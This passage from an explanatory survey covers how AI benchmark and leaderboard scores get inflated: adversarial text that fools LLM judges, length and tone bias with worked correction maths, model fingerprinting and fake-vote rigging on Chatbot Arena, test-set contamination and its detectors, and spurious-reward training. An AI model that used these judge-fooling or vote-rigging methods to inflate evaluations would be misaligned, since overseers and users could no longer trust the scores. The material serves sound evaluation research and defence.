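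The survey also covers Alibaba's commercial judge, PAI-Judge. Its defences stopped conventional attacks, but specially tuned text followed by long irrelevant padding raised average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that judges that grade images along with text are also highly vulnerable to attacks that inflate scores.

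In safety testing, the judge decides whether a model's reply to a dangerous request was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that such judges are overconfident and become less reliable on unfamiliar material. Models can also write replies that sound harmful but are deliberately deceptive, and the judge counts them as real harm, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Splitting the text into different units before the judge reads it, or having several judges vote, helps only partly.

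Most of these are worst-case tests that use text designed to fool the judge. They don't estimate how many published scores are wrong.

### Length, formatting and tone

Much more often, a developer raises its score with answers that are just longer, neater or more cheerful. In the comparisons that Zheng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and humans 64%, so replacing the judge with people would not remove the bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

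Tone also affects which answers win. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model labelled the tone of chatbot answers on a five-step scale. "Very positive" answers, meaning enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones, beat neutral answers 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead. The label covers general cheerfulness as well as flattery, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. When Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

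Training a model to please such judges may improve little else. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language-model judges with more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended and found no correlation.

### Holding style equal

Evaluators can estimate how much of a score is associated with style and subtract it. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the Arena at the time, includes the style of the two answers in the Bradley-Terry calculation.

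For each battle, the software divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. This gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The software does the same for headings, bold text and lists. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the model strengths and style weights that together best fit the votes. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, so it reflects which model would win if both answers had the same style.

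An example that considers only answer length can be solved by hand. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles. A writes the longer answer in 800 of them and wins 80% of those. A writes the shorter answer in the other 200 and wins half. Its overall win rate is 74%, which is a lead of about 182 points on the Arena's scale.

The regression assumes that A's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two models' strengths, multiplied by some length factor when A's answer is longer and divided by the same factor when it is shorter. A's odds are 4 to 1 when it writes more and 1 to 1 when it writes less, so

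strength ratio × length factor = 4

strength ratio ÷ length factor = 1

Both numbers must be 2. With answers of equal length, A would win two battles for every one B won, or 67%, and its lead would be 120 points, a third smaller than the original lead.

In the real data, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of otherwise even matches. The weight for lists was 0.031, and the weights for headings and bold text were smaller. When length was left out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. The correction dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

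AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a similar correction, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). It predicts the judge's choice from the request, the model and the difference in answer length, then sets that difference to zero. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the judge had overvalued length compared with human voters. But the voters like long answers too, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the judge's remaining preference is sound.

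The regression doesn't measure why the longer answer won. A's long answers in the example may have been padded, or they may have shown the working a student needed to follow the solution. In the second case, the correction removes a third of A's lead even though the extra length was useful. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem could make an answer both longer and better. Correcting for tone could similarly penalise a model for following instructions. "Very negative" answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time in Arena's data, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

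LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two cases. An evaluator could show some voters a concise answer and others the same answer with padding or with extra explanation. Until someone does that, a buyer who wants explanations may find the uncorrected score more useful, while someone building a product with a strict length limit should prefer the corrected one.

Developers can also game a score that is corrected for length. The correction raised the null model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the model's fixed text was short.

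### Faked votes

On an open leaderboard, an attacker can also cast votes that don't reflect anyone's opinion of the answers. The Arena's battles are anonymous, so the attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer.

Identifying the model behind an anonymous answer turned out to be easy. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time. The Arena already discarded votes in which an answer named the model, so they also trained a simple classifier on the words each model tends to use in reply to a given prompt. With well-chosen prompts, it distinguished most of the 22 models tested from the others with over 95% accuracy. Prompts about mathematics or programming, and prompts in languages other than English, worked best.

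In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of identifying the right model out of 25, and their classifier was correct about 79% of the time. On real Arena answers from three models, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30. *InterPol* (2026) describes a newer detector that is trained on a target model's answers and can then recognise that model from the text of an answer alone. Identification is less certain when the attacker doesn't choose the prompt. On randomly chosen Arena conversations, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, identified open-weight models with over 80% precision but did much worse on proprietary ones.

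Huang and colleagues then added fake votes to a copy of the Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed the attacker could spot the target model with 95% accuracy, and had the attacker vote only when that model seemed to be present.

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
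| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Any one model appeared in only about one battle in 65, so most of the attacker's effort went into battles that didn't include the target model. Min and colleagues used those battles to raise the target's ranking indirectly. If target A has often beaten B, a fake win for B over C makes B look stronger, and A's past wins over B then count for more. When the attacker knew the models' identities, 20,000 fake votes cast with this method raised models from around 92nd place by about 10 places, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only in the target's own battles. When half of the identities were unknown, the gain fell to between 4 and 6 places. The paper's abstract says that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the ten-place gains took 20,000. The paper counts every battle as a vote, so its figures are comparable to the last column of the table.

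A new model's score is easier to move because the model has few votes. Suppose a model has fought 1,000 battles, enough for a place on the leaderboard, and won half of them against equally strong opponents. Adding 300 fake wins would raise its win rate to 62% and its score by about 80 points. The Arena may also show new models more often, which would make fake wins quicker to collect.

Fleisig and colleagues raised models' rankings without false votes. Starting with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, they added battles in the language that most favored the model they wanted to raise. Extra battles in Hungarian, each recording a real preference, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Adding copies of a chosen rival also raised some models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten.

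The number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. In this dataset, gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. On the Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, the same share would be about 100,000 votes. Its smaller leaderboards for programming and search are therefore much easier targets.

### Which defences worked

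With no defences in place, the main expense in Huang and colleagues' attack was the $440 needed to build the classifier. Logins, limits on votes per account and tests to exclude bots all raise the cost, and the Arena either had these or was adding them. Rejecting repeated prompts would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so the 45,000 battles needed to get from second place to first would cost $99,000. But the classifier that Min and colleagues built also worked on prompts it had never seen, and an attacker with one like it could avoid most of that cost.

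Checks on voters' behaviour catch careless attackers. Suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Comparing each user's votes with normal voting patterns also worked until the attacker mixed in ordinary votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, making about 20% of the votes ordinary cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. An evaluator can also publish a slightly altered ranking and look for accounts whose votes follow it, but this gives honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

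Discarding surprising results worked less well. Even a strict filter left the best methods with gains of six or seven places out of ten, and it also discarded real upsets. Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter inserted copies by giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest possible jump from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

Another option is to choose who votes. The Decoder reports that changing the top-ranked model on MT-Bench would require removing 92 of its 3,355 human ratings, whereas removing two votes was enough on Chatbot Arena. The researchers attribute the difference to MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions. However, a small panel of experts is less representative of the public that will use the model, and its judgments may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

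### Whether anyone has done it

The vote-rigging experiments all ran on stored data, not on the live ranking. Huang and colleagues, who worked with the Arena's developers, included a statement that the Arena team knew of no attempts to manipulate it as of January 2025. This is some reassurance about crude attacks, which the Arena's checks should catch, but much weaker evidence about disguised votes. Battles in a favourable language, for instance, might not look like manipulation.

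Bettors, like developers, have a motive to manipulate Arena scores. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lets people bet on the Arena's scores for 2026 and settles the bets on the score without style correction. Only about $89,000 was traded, but that is still many times the cost of attacking an undefended leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged Arena votes to win such bets. The claim remains unconfirmed, and the Arena disputed that such an attack would get past its filters.

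## Mathematics tests whose questions were in the training data

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer that a program can check, so a pleasant style or fake votes can't raise a model's score. But popular benchmarks and their solutions are freely available on the web, so a model may memorize the answers during training and score higher as a result.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on it. To check how much of such scores came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a second test, GSM1k, that no model could have seen. Their results are now out of date, because they cover old models and problems that no longer challenge the leading models, but their method is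 still the most direct way to measure how far contamination has inflated a score.

The team worked at the data company Scale AI, which paid annotators about $180,000 for the project. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

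A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K suggests memorisation only if GSM1k is no harder. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data was older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both, although one, GPT-2 XL, solved under 1% of either set, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

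| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French developer Mistral scored lower on the new questions at nearly every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The scores of the best models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fell very little or rose slightly.

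The drops also depended on the prompt. With different worked examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by 2.3 points instead of 6.2, and one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 3.5 instead of 0.5. The pattern across model families was more consistent than any single model's figure. A model whose score dropped could still have learned to solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

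### How large a gap has to be

A model that scores 80% on 1,200 questions would probably score slightly differently on another 1,200 of the same kind, because some sets happen to be easier for it. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,200) = 0.0115, or 1.15 points. A gap between two scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 1.6 points. If only chance separates the scores, the gap will be within 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 points, 95% of the time. A 2-point gap between a test and a newly written version of it could therefore come from chance alone or partly from memorisation.

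Detecting a smaller gap takes far more questions, about 12,300 in each test for a gap of 1 point at the same accuracy. The AIME competition has only 30 questions a year, so a model's scores in two different years could easily differ by 20 points through luck.

By this standard, 17 of the 63 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did significantly worse on GSM1k, when chance would produce one or two. A few more appear significant in the published table, because its p-values fit a one-sided test even though they are labelled two-sided. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) All six Phi models dropped, and this consistency within a family is further evidence, although two of the drops were small enough to be chance.

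### Memory explains only part of the drop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model made the GSM8K test questions, adjusted for length, and compared this with the model's drop in score. The paper's main text gives a rank correlation of 0.36 between the two, but its abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation. If the main text is right, the correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks.

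The exceptions suggest other causes. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though the models assigned GSM8K high probabilities and their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions fairly low probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Choosing versions this way would be a selection effect like the one on Chatbot Arena, and it would not require any leaked questions.

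A strong model may also have seen the questions but be able to solve them anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of scoring lower on the fresh test, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. A matched fresh test measures how inflated a score is, but it doesn't show the cause, and it misses any contamination that left the score unchanged. It is also expensive, and it stops being fresh if its questions leak into training data. Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the developers' servers to test commercial models, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked.

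### Finishing the question from memory

An easier check is to show a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, using MATH-500, a set of 500 problems harder than GSM8K's. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued, word for word, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

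For the full test, the team cut off each question after 60% of its text, had the model write its most likely continuation, and counted how often this matched the missing part exactly. As a control, they repeated the test on questions published after the model.

| Benchmark | Exact completions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exact completions by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
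| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench questions, it got 2% right. This difference is hard to explain without memorisation, since the missing text often contained information needed to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

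The control questions are essential because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama three, although both models were older than the questions. The test needs only the text a model produces, so outsiders can run it on commercial models. But it detects only verbatim memory. A model that learned the questions in different words would pass, and so might one that has learned not to recite its training data. The test may also miss a memorised solution, such as the published fix for a software fault, if the model can't recite the question.

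### Learning from coin flips

MATH-500 was also a popular benchmark for research on reinforcement learning. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to each practice problem, a program rewards those that match the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with progressively worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, improved with all of them.

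| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin flip regardless of what the model had written, gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They seldom helped Llama or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Qwen also gained less on new questions. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was newer than all the models' training data, the incomplete and false rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

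These results are a serious problem for research on training methods. Suppose a team invents a reward that needs no answer key and finds that it adds 20 points to Qwen's MATH-500 score. Rewards assigned at random would have raised the score as much, so the gain doesn't show that the new reward can provide most of the benefit of correct answers. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve models from other families. Many papers on such methods had relied mainly or entirely on Qwen.

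Some reported gains were also measured from baseline scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the same model can do with a better prompt, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training when they left out the official chat format, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level.

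### Why random rewards might work

Random rewards are as likely to encourage an answer as to discourage it, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping keeps their effects from cancelling out. Clipping is a standard limit on how far one round of training can change a word's probability, in this case by 20% of its starting value. Once the probability has risen past the upper limit, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still lower it. Once it has fallen past the lower limit, only rewards have an effect.

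In an example from Wu and colleagues, a word that starts at 50% probability can cross either limit, at 40% or 60%. A word that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so only the upward correction can ever apply. Clipping could therefore make random rewards push the model towards whatever it was already very likely to write.

On this account, what Qwen was already likely to write matters, and Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to reason in Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no means of running it, and 61% of those answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%. The team got much of the same benefit without any training by making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which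 raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Wu and colleagues argue that the random rewards mainly brought out memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed its performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence about MATH-500, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. New competition problems would be a fairer comparison, but AIME 2025 has too few questions to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

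Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their experiments, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of the words in Qwen's output, and the model often improved when they turned it off. They argue that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards do less harm. They also got gains outside the Qwen2.5 family. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. The training then became unstable, and the model's score collapsed.

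Chen and colleagues' Llama experiment can't support their conclusion that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because they report that both the original Llama model and the teacher it imitated show contamination on MATH-500. A smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model failed to make similar gains in their tests, which is evidence against the idea that memory alone is enough to cause them. However, Shao and colleagues had found that the same model did improve, only more slowly.

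The instructions may matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of nonsense. The results differed sharply depending on whether the nonsense came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt can evidently supply information that the reward does not.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause still open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations could also both be right, since a model can have memorised answers and also have a useful habit of writing code. The truncated questions are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but nobody has shown how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memorisation. In either case, the practical advice for anyone choosing a training method is to include a random-reward control and test several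 model families on new questions.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with a known rate of false alarms, which fresh tests and truncated questions lack. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other.

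The evaluator joins the questions in their published order into one long text and records the probability the model assigns to it. The evaluator then does the same for 99 random shuffles. If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking of all 100 versions, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. In general,

p = (number of shuffles likelier than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

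If none of the 99 shuffles is likelier, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four are, p = 0.05.

This version cannot give a p-value below 0.01 without more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a more sensitive one. It divides the file into about 50 pieces, compares the published order in each piece with the average of its shuffles, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order is consistently more likely. They tried it on a model they had trained with various test sets mixed into the training data. In the main experiment, the method detected every test set that appeared at least ten times in the data and none that appeared only once. In further trials, the detection threshold was about four copies.

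Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. They found hints of mild contamination for MMLU, the general knowledge test, and a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. That p-value is borderline, since dozens of tests will sometimes produce a low one by luck. They found no sign of contamination for GSM8K, even in Mistral 7B (p = 0.51), though the Mistral family scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Both results can be true because a model may have been trained on similar problems, or on GSM8K's own problems scattered over many web pages, without having been trained on the file in order.

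The ordering test has two requirements that are often not met. The published order of the questions must be arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that it was not in at least 14 of MMLU's files. The evaluator also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to long texts, which commercial services now rarely provide. Even when both requirements are met, the test misses questions that appeared in the training data in a different order, with different wording or one at a time.

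### Marker strings and watermarks

The simplest way for an evaluator to make contamination easier to detect is to put a marker in every test file before publishing the test. The marker is a long random string that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the marker and see whether it produces the second. If the second half has 16 characters, each with 16 possible values, the chance of guessing it at random is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

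A model that completes the marker correctly has therefore almost certainly trained on text containing it, though that text might be a web page discussing the marker rather than the test itself. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because people who copy them to another site may omit the marker, and a developer can delete the marker while keeping the questions.

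A watermark puts the signal in the wording of the questions. Suppose an evaluator writes two equally natural versions of each of 1,000 questions, flips a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other secret. A model that has never seen the test should assign a higher probability to the published version about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it does so 560 times, almost four standard deviations above the expected number, contamination is the likely explanation. The watermark survives if someone copies only the questions from the file. Checking for it also requires access to the model's probabilities, and rewording the questions can erase it.

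### Reworded and translated questions

Developers often try to prevent contamination by deleting training documents that share long runs of words with a test. This only catches close copies. One GSM8K problem begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." A web page could reword this as "Two of James's friends each get three pages from him, two times every week." The two versions don't share even three consecutive words, and an Arabic translation would share none.

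Detectors that use a model's probabilities also have trouble with such changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that well-known methods of this kind work well on exact copies but worse on paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small wording changes can alter a detector's result.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, even though its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. Training on a realistic number of these reworded questions raised a model's accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark. In controlled experiments, scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, rose by up to 22 points, while scores on a comparison benchmark stayed flat.

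This finding means the GSM1k method can miss training on reworded questions. If that practice also helps with new questions in the same style, the model will do equally well on the old test and its fresh copy. The paper recommends also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, because a gain on the target alone suggests that the model has learned something specific to that test. But gains can carry over between benchmarks, since training on rewordings from one programming benchmark also raised scores on another.

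### Detectors on recent models

Researchers often rate a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen item above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and tested ten detectors on them. Some detectors worked at first but became less accurate after reinforcement learning, a normal stage in training such models, while much of the inflation in the models' benchmark scores remained.

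When the contamination came at the very end of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so there was little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect. This fits the evidence on reworded questions, since in both cases the model learned something about the whole test as well as its individual questions.

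A newer method has had better results, but under easier conditions. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have a model predict words in a passage twice, first with the passage alone and then after extracts from three similar documents. The extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text but interfere with memorised text. In one patent document from a model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

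The method needs only the model's text output. It scored 0.95 at telling seen datasets from unseen ones across 11 open models, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for three older text-only methods. The signal mostly remained after later fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences, but Lau and colleagues did not test the method against the reinforcement learning that weakened detectors in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their unseen datasets were also newer than the models, so the method may partly be detecting differences between old and new text. They also tried it on commercial frontier models but describe those results as mainly exploratory.

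For the leading models of late 2026, a clear positive result from one of these tests is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Even a correct negative result can soon become outdated, because the next crawl of the web may pick up a benchmark that is clean today, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by using questions written after the model's training data ends. They can also keep the questions secret, if whoever paid for the benchmark has agreed not to see them.

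## Buying training material that resembles the test

Even when a benchmark's questions stay secret, a developer can pay people to write similar ones. According to documents that Business Insider reported on in July 2025, xAI paid for work by contractors of the data company Scale AI to raise its Grok model's rank on WebDev Arena, a coding leaderboard. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, reported that the chief executive of LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, called this kind of work normal. It isn't clear whether the work raised Grok's rank or made Grok better at building websites outside the leaderboard.

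WebDev Arena works like Chatbot Arena, except that visitors ask for web pages and compare the running results. Willison (2024) pointed out in *WebDev Arena* that the site is effectively a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web pages. Contractors could therefore write useful practice material for it without seeing any voter's request.

### The market in practice tasks

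Scale AI's annotators also wrote GSM1k, the fresh copy of GSM8K, so the company has worked on both raising scores and checking them. It has since lost much of its business with AI developers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that several mostly stopped using Scale after Meta effectively took it over, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying. More than 35 new companies now sell training environments.

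An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a travel site or a software project, with tasks and usually an automatic grader. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Buyers therefore often want tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment companies and AI developers about this market. The prices in their article, and those from Kourabi and Patel, date from around the start of 2026.

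| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical contract, per quarter | six or seven figures | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

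At these prices, a thousand tasks modelled on one benchmark would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, plus the computing needed to train on them, which the environment company Mechanize puts at about $2,400 per task. Large developers can easily afford this. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and IEEE Spectrum puts total investment by AI laboratories in the billions.

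Some of this material closely follows known benchmarks. Barber and Denain describe coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a bug in a real software project so that its tests pass. They also mention that Prime Intellect, which runs an open exchange for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

The same procedure can produce a benchmark or training tasks that resemble one. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, starts with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one of the project's tests fails without it, all of those failing tests pass with it, and nothing else breaks. This and other filters leave 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading developers to use similar methods for training. DeepSeek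 trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

But developers are also buying tasks that don't look much like any well-known benchmark. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments are moving away from the SWE-bench style towards realistic work settings with issue trackers and code editors. Demand is also growing for tasks based on routine business work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. A developer that only wanted better benchmark scores would have little reason to pay for these tasks.

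### Practice without copied questions

Unlike contamination, training on the test task doesn't require any of the test's questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check for overlap, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared runs of words, near-duplicates and similar meanings. The benchmarks included Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete work by typing commands into a computer. Such a check can remove copied questions, but the remaining tasks are still practice for the same kind of work.

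A developer can also find training material that resembles a test without buying any. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to pick out similar documents from the whole collection. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the questions, scoring about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so filters for copied questions would not catch documents like these.

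The innocent explanation for buying this material is that models learn skills through practice. A model that has repaired thousands of programs should be better at repairing programs, and customers pay for that skill. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to purchased environments played a huge part in the improvement of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an informed guess by industry analysts, without a controlled comparison, but it would be surprising if so much practice taught the models nothing useful.

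However, the skill may be narrower than the score suggests. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Similarly, a model trained for WebDev Arena might build excellent React pages but be no better at using a particular company's tools.

The model may instead have learned mostly what the test rewards. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, the speaker cited OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's worry that teams may be making models that are better at Arena rather than better overall. Voters on WebDev Arena see the finished page, so a model could win by making prettier pages without writing better code.

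A rise in the score on the practised test fits all three readings. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the test or change how much practice the other models get.

### Newer models with their head start removed

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 base models (models not yet trained as chatbots), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers started to mention in their technical reports practices such as adding worked instructions to the main training data, rewriting documents as questions and answers, or choosing the mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores.

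Newer models often used more computing power, so the team had to separate that from everything else that had changed. They estimated each model's training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The older Llama 2 70B is almost nine times the size, but it trained on only 2 trillion tokens and so used a similar amount, 8.4 × 10²³. The team then fitted this equation to the scores:

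A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

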